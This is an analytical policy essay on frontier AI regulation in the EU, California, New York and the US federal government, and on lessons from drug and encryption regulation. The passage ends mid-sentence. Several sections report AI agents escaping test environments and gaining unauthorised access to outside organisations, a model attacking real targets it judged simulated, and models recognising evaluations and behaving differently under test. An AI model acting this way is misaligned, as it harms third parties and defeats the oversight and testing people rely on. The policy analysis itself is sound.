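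The code of practice came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Its safety chapter asks developers of the largest models to write down in advance which risks they would not accept, test for them, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. It also asks them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, while Meta refused. Firms that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

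### What SB 1047 would have required

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter about release. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. It also covered some expensive modifications of those models.

Before training the model, the developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm, and would have required yearly outside audits from 2026.

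The developer, rather than an official, would have approved the model, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the model caused serious harm. An earlier version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers and treated false statements to it as perjury. Bustamante reports that Wiener removed both provisions in August 2024 after advice from industry. The bill kept a nine-member board that could update which models the law covered.

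The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as the global centre of AI (CalChamber, 2024). OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. This warning was weaker than it sounded, because the bill would have applied to companies doing business in California wherever they trained their models.

The objection about open models was stronger. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't switch off the copies or control what other people do with them. The final bill required a shutdown ability only for models under the developer's control, but the developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a disaster. Universities and start-ups that relied on free models feared that companies such as Meta would stop publishing them.

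Wiener replied that lawmakers had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and "then wringing our hands", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Supporters also pointed out that a start-up without $100 million to spend on training would have had few or no duties. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the August changes, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to nine.

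### The veto and the experts

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he objected mainly to the bill's size threshold. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.

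These objections conflict with one another. Covering dangerous small models would have widened the law and increased the burden on the small firms that opponents wanted to protect. Regulating by use, as the AI Act does for hiring software, works poorly when the same customer can use a model to write a letter or attack a power grid. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. When a technology has no track record, requiring such evidence puts the burden of proof on those who want the rule.

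Newsom asked a group of experts for that evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect incident reports.

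The experts drew partly on history. Tobacco companies had known about the dangers of smoking and hidden them, and oil companies had accurately forecast global warming internally while publicly casting doubt on the science. The early internet showed that design choices made without much thought for security are hard to reverse. Alan Westin had given a similar warning about government databanks in 1974.

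Tobacco and oil are good evidence for disclosure because the companies knew more than the public. These cases can't show what a state loses by wrongly refusing or delaying a useful product, since lack of access to cigarettes caused few deaths. They also concern dangers that the companies had already found. A duty to disclose does less about dangers that a developer hasn't looked for, which is presumably why the experts also wanted outside testing.

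### From safeguards to disclosure

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, stressed that the law would strengthen the state's ability to monitor advanced systems and respond to incidents.

Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report when they release a model, and send risk summaries to the state for models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or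 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The law kept the measure of computing power that Newsom had criticised a year earlier. It dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the compulsory audits. The law firm Steptoe describes it as narrower than earlier proposals. Dropping the audits was odd, because the experts had argued for outside evaluation.

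A developer can now break the law by failing to follow its own framework. This makes published promises more credible, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year (California Governor's Office, 2025), and these could address the problem if companies' frameworks become vague.

New York made a similar retreat in less time. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed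 to amend it.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced most of the text with wording close to California's and removed the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless federal law preempts it first.

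| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Act, systemic-risk models | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Before release | Test; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Test and reduce risks | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Similar to SB 53 |
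| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue, so the bad publicity from breaking California's law probably matters more than the fine.

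### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU kept its rules for AI models but delayed the older ones. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, exams and lending were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The official reason was that standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that tell developers how to test for bias or accuracy, and governments were late in appointing national regulators and setting up inspection. The regulation's preamble states that these delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected" and that keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly, but it gives no figure.

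The Commission's low estimate in 2021 depended partly on standards that it expected would spare small firms from working out their own methods, but the standards did not arrive in time. Lawmakers also revisited the cost of quality management and extended a simplified procedure, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized ones.

Late standards delayed the EU's rule while the products stayed on sale, whereas the FDA's shortage of reviewers had delayed the drugs themselves. The Commission first proposed that the duties start only once the standards were available. The final law sets fixed dates, which are easier for firms to plan around but could cause the same problem again if the standards slip further.

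The delay also has a lasting effect because a system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could sell it to new private customers for years without complying, while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to comply from the start.

The same regulation that relaxed some rules also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the developer has taken reasonable precautions against that use. It left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

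### The first year of enforcement

The AI Office could not enforce the model rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents, test models, impose fines and order developers to reduce risks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions.

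The first serious test concerned events from that summer. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

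In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It may not, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that a developer's duty to manage the risks of a model it sells covers how it tests that model. If that argument fails, the European rules apply too late, because a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it.

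California's law covers internal use, but its definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody might count only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

By early December the AI Office had not opened a formal case. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it might open cases against both companies that month or in January. So there are no fines or rulings yet to show how strictly the office will apply the model rules.

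There is even less evidence about costs and delayed releases. The EU's statement about a heavier burden concerns firms preparing for high-risk duties that had not begun, and it does not cover frontier models. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with regulators was about using personal data for training, and the AI Act's model duties had not started. In California a developer can publish its report on the day of release, so SB 53 creates no waiting period to measure. A company might still postpone a model because its own framework requires more testing, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it would have done the same without the law. New York's Act can't provide evidence until 2027.

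## United States federal action on frontier models, 2025 to 2026

Congress has passed no law on the release of frontier models. The federal government has instead acted through presidential orders and the Commerce Department's export controls. In June 2026, an export order led a developer to take two models off the market for 18 days.

### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, with limits on how many most countries could buy, but it also covered model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has a model's weights and knows its design can run a full copy. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless it had published them for anyone to download. The rule also exempted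 closed models less powerful than the best published one.

Biden's officials said the most powerful models could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Their exemption for weaker models was a version of the foreign availability argument, since a licence achieves little when foreigners can download a better model for free.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It also complained that the rule downgraded dozens of friendly countries to a second tier. Companies never had to follow the licence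 requirement, so neither side's forecast was tested.

### A voluntary review

Trump had also revoked Biden's 2023 order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. By May 2026 he was ready to sign a new order that would bring back some government review. A draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and PPC Land reports that the industry pushed back, as did David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he feared the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period from 90 days to 30.

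The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The government tests models for "advanced cyber capabilities" with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts.
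3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it avoids Governor Newsom's objection that California's SB 1047 regulated models by size alone. But a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will exceed a classified threshold, although it could do so for a limit on computing power. The procedure also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

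The order does not specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

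### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software vulnerabilities.

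According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

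In the 1990s, encryption companies often sold Americans the weaker export version of their products because supporting one version was cheaper. Anthropic could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones, so a rule about foreigners had the effect of a ban in the United States.

Officials, most of them anonymous, gave several reasons for the decision. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He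 would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

The need to harden government systems is the most persuasive of these reasons, because it would hold even if the bypass was trivial. A short delay can be valuable if defenders use it well. Trump's order had given agencies 30 days to make cyber defence a priority, and the controls ended two days before that deadline. But the letter also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it for defence, so for two weeks it slowed some of the work that the delay was meant to allow time for.

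In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in law.

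Amazon's report included one case in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker one. Anthropic ran these tests itself and was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

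This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have got from the model, which by Anthropic's account was better at hacking than any other when its safeguards were off. Foreign substitutes were also worse. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July with weights that anyone would be able to download. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models got to step 28.5 with their safeguards off. Restricting the American models could therefore still have denied foreign attackers a more capable model, provided they could get past the safeguards.

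On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had weaker safeguards. This order made sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to the public.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The company also promised to give the government more access to its most capable models before release. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards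 and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly, though strong safeguards can still be too weak if a model is dangerous enough.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic has not published the real figures, but as an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, or about ten harmless requests for every harmful one. Each mistaken block is a small inconvenience, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. But programmers will face that inconvenience for as long as the classifier stays in place, whereas the shutdown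 lasted 18 days.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. The requirement applies at once, and the department can skip the public comments it would normally seek for a regulation. The department had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

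The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But that ground concerns particular countries, and the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons.

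The department could apply export controls inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which covers releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals there. The rule doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign nationals.

An Indian engineer at Anthropic who works directly with a model's weights has probably received technology in this sense. It is much less clear that an Indian customer in Seattle has received any, because the customer sees only the model's answers and never the weights or the code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

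The department could answer that access can reveal the technology indirectly. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument unconvincing. With effort, people can also work out a program's source code from the finished version, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs. Distillation is a better reason to limit bulk use by suspicious accounts than to stop a student from asking one question.

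Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, was more sympathetic to the government and thought it had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### How voluntary is the review?

Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the procedure in the June order.

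That answer is the best evidence for the claim in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary "in name only". The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the official responsible for export controls had made much the same point. Another developer, OpenAI, had already released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after the government asked it to, according to Spencer Fane.

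OpenAI's case also shows that officials were pressing more than one company, though only Anthropic is known to have received such a letter. Both facts are relevant to the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

The administration finished the details of the voluntary review in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it had not published them by September. They were still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models they covered, who could read them and whether a developer could still share a model with foreign governments. A company that wants to comply may therefore have to ask officials what the rules are, as encryption exporters did in the 1990s.

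In his June letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter included no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Under the 1962 drug law, by contrast, the FDA must offer a company a hearing before it refuses to approve a drug. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

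Some analysts want Congress to decide which agency does what. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that CAISI lead the testing. The June order gave the main role to the NSA, which knows more about hacking than CAISI but works more secretly.

### What the bills would change

Two days after Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Such a freeze is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that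 would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

The audits would subject developers' work to outside checks, a requirement that California had dropped from its own law. But with two audits a year, a model could be on sale for months before an auditor looked at it, whereas the concern about Fable 5 arose within three days of its release. A freeze starting in January 2027 would probably also have suspended New York's RAISE Act just as it took effect. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan is one of them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

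By late July the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was also before the House. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

The Senate proposal went furthest in controlling model releases. In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on its terms, based on accounts from aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about how much power the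 government should have and who would run the safety tests.

| | Executive order, 2 June | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show what | Developers may offer a model for testing | Anthropic must justify a licence | Developers must design for safety; the government must judge a model unsafe to block it |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody, under the order itself | The Commerce Department, for foreign users | The federal government |
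| What the developer can do about it | Decline to take part | Apply for a licence or sue | Challenge the decision in court |
| State AI laws | Unaffected | Unaffected | Overridden |

The Senate draft would put more of the burden of proof on the government than premarket approval does, because a model could go on sale unless officials acted. How much this helps a developer depends on whether a block stays in force during a lawsuit. If it does and the case takes six months, the developer could win after newer models have made its own obsolete. If the court suspends the block, a dangerous model could be in use for those six months and do harm that a later ruling could not undo. The House Intelligence Committee chose the first approach for encryption in 1997, when it wanted courts to halt sales as soon as the attorney general sued.

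Unlike the Senate's approach, House plans from November would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. California now gives developers 15 days in most cases to report a safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. If Congress set a limit of ten days, the Senate's approach would apply it everywhere, while the House plans would apply it in California but keep New York's 72 hours. A company operating nationally would still have to meet New York's limit, so the House plans would protect the public better but give developers less of the uniformity they want from a federal law.

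### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any that Congress does not pass before the new members arrive will lapse. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the election but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

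The new Congress will have little official analysis of costs. The June order came without a cost estimate, and the letter to Anthropic was not a regulation, so the usual requirement to compare costs and benefits did not apply. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost only after a committee approves it, and the senators had not made any text public for it to analyze. Its reports cover government spending and companies' compliance costs, but they don't normally estimate the loss from a delayed model or the benefit of a prevented attack.

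Even the harm from the June shutdown would be hard to estimate. Most customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the difference between the two. Losing Mythos 5 probably mattered more to the organisations using it for defence. The greatest harm may be to trust abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and they advise such countries to seek guarantees of access and to keep open models as a backup. The leading open models now come from Chinese companies. To weigh these harms against the shutdown's benefit, officials would need to estimate the chance that someone would have used Fable 5 in a serious attack during those 18 days, and the government has published no figure for that.

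## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the administration might let developers release advanced models only once they had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing the idea, reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon played down the idea. Both sides cite the history of drug regulation, and people cite the histories of encryption and data protection in much the same way. Each comparison relies on a fact about the older technology that may not be true of a frontier model.

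### Approval before release

The case for requiring approval before sale starts with competition. A company that spends six months testing a model loses customers to one that spends six weeks, and a disclosure law doesn't change that. If every model has to pass the same tests, the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage. Javorsky makes this argument in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* and wants developers to carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do, because software is so hard to recall. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in frontier AI development.

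AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) puts more weight on evidence. It argues that drugs were once as opaque as AI is now, and that the FDA changed this by requiring companies to study their products in order to sell them. The history supports this, since about a third of the older products that the FDA ruled on after 1962 failed when proof that they worked was required. AI Now would ask AI developers for evidence of benefit as well as safety. That works for software that reads X-rays, which testers can compare with radiologists, but it is harder for a general-purpose model, whose maker seldom claims anything specific enough to test. The institute therefore thinks FDA-style rules suit finished applications better than the underlying models, for which it wants at least documentation.

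Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, has also examined whether the agency's methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing with a veto. The veto lets the regulator insist on good tests, and a company with more products on the way has good reason to keep the regulator's trust. But Carpenter and Ezell think the system depends on conditions that drugs meet and frontier models mostly do not.

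A regulator has to know what it is approving. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, but developers and customers can keep changing an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, and Fable 5 returned from its June shutdown with a new classifier. A regulator could count these as one, two or three products. Requiring approval for every change would also delay safety fixes, but if no change needs approval, the approval may soon apply to a version that nobody uses.

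The regulator also has to know what to look for. Doctors have long known that drugs can damage the liver, and they can measure the damage. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate in similar patients is below about one in 1,000. Testers cannot make this calculation for a disaster that has never happened and that they may not have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

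Finally, the danger from an AI model, unlike that from a failed drug, can spread even if the developer never releases it. Someone could steal the model or build a similar one in a country without the rule. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should begin before a large training run, and think that common rules between countries would matter far more for AI than for medicines.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could probably detect it, and few companies can afford it. Governments could start with registration and incident reports, then use what they learn to design better tests, much as American drug law developed between 1906 and 1962. California and the EU have taken roughly this first step. Carpenter and Ezell also give the main objection to going slowly, which is that a catastrophe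 might happen before governments have learned enough. Inspection would also need far more people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

Opponents of approval care most about delay. Their essay contrasts the 10–15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models, which "often come and go in just 10-15 months". The comparison is unfair because most of those years go on research and trials, and the FDA's target for a standard review is ten months. But even ten months is long for a model. If a developer finishes a better model every year and each one waits ten months for approval, each reaches the public ten months late. With a 30-day review, the longest that Trump's June order allows, the delay is one month. An approval system for AI would have to review models much faster than the FDA reviews drugs. The tests would have to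 be quick too, because most of the cost of drug approval lies in the experiments, as Carpenter and Ezell note.

The essay also argues that holding back a general-purpose model delays progress in every industry at once. That is true, and it increases the harm from slow regulation. However, a company waiting for a new model can usually use last year's, while a patient waiting for the first treatment for a disease has no earlier treatment to use. A dangerous general-purpose model could also do harm in many industries at once.

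### When the product recognises the test

The result of a good drug trial should also apply to similar patients later, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested. Frontier models often can, so they may behave differently in tests than after release. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

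Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it or acting on it. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, testers will see it misbehave in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4% of runs

If it suspects a test in only 20% of real uses, the true rate is

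0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%

The test makes the model look six times safer than it is. Running ten times as many tests would not help, because it would only measure the 1.4% more precisely.

In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, reviewers who examined the model's internal workings judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique, argues that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

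The effect can also make a model behave worse. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards off and an internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a real problem even when the model thinks the scenario is fake.

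So a regulator can learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, which is a problem for approval because it depends on passed tests. Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and European regulators began requiring tests on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but a model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

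The equivalent of a road test is watching the model in real use. A test before release would then be like the indirect signs used for accelerated drug approval, which need confirming later. The FDA's record on follow-up is discouraging. Companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies (31%) five years after their drugs were approved in 2008, according to a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell. Watching models is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

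Tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a network, suffer less from this problem, because success shows the ability whether the model treats the setting as a test or as real. These tests may still miss a sudden jump in ability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological danger, but doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a jump to that level in advance.

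### Copying an algorithm and copying a model

Government controls on encryption slowed the spread of finished products but failed to contain published methods, so they don't prove that governments can't control software, as people often claim. A frontier model can resemble either a finished product or a published method, depending on how its developer releases it.

| | Published encryption method | Model with published weights | Model served from a data centre |
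|---|---|---|---|
| To copy it, someone needs | A description and a programmer | A download | To steal the weights |
| To run it, someone needs | An ordinary computer | Powerful chips, bought or rented | An account |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | No | No | Yes |

Training a rival model from nothing is much harder than writing an encryption program. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what a leading chip of the early 2020s could do, would need

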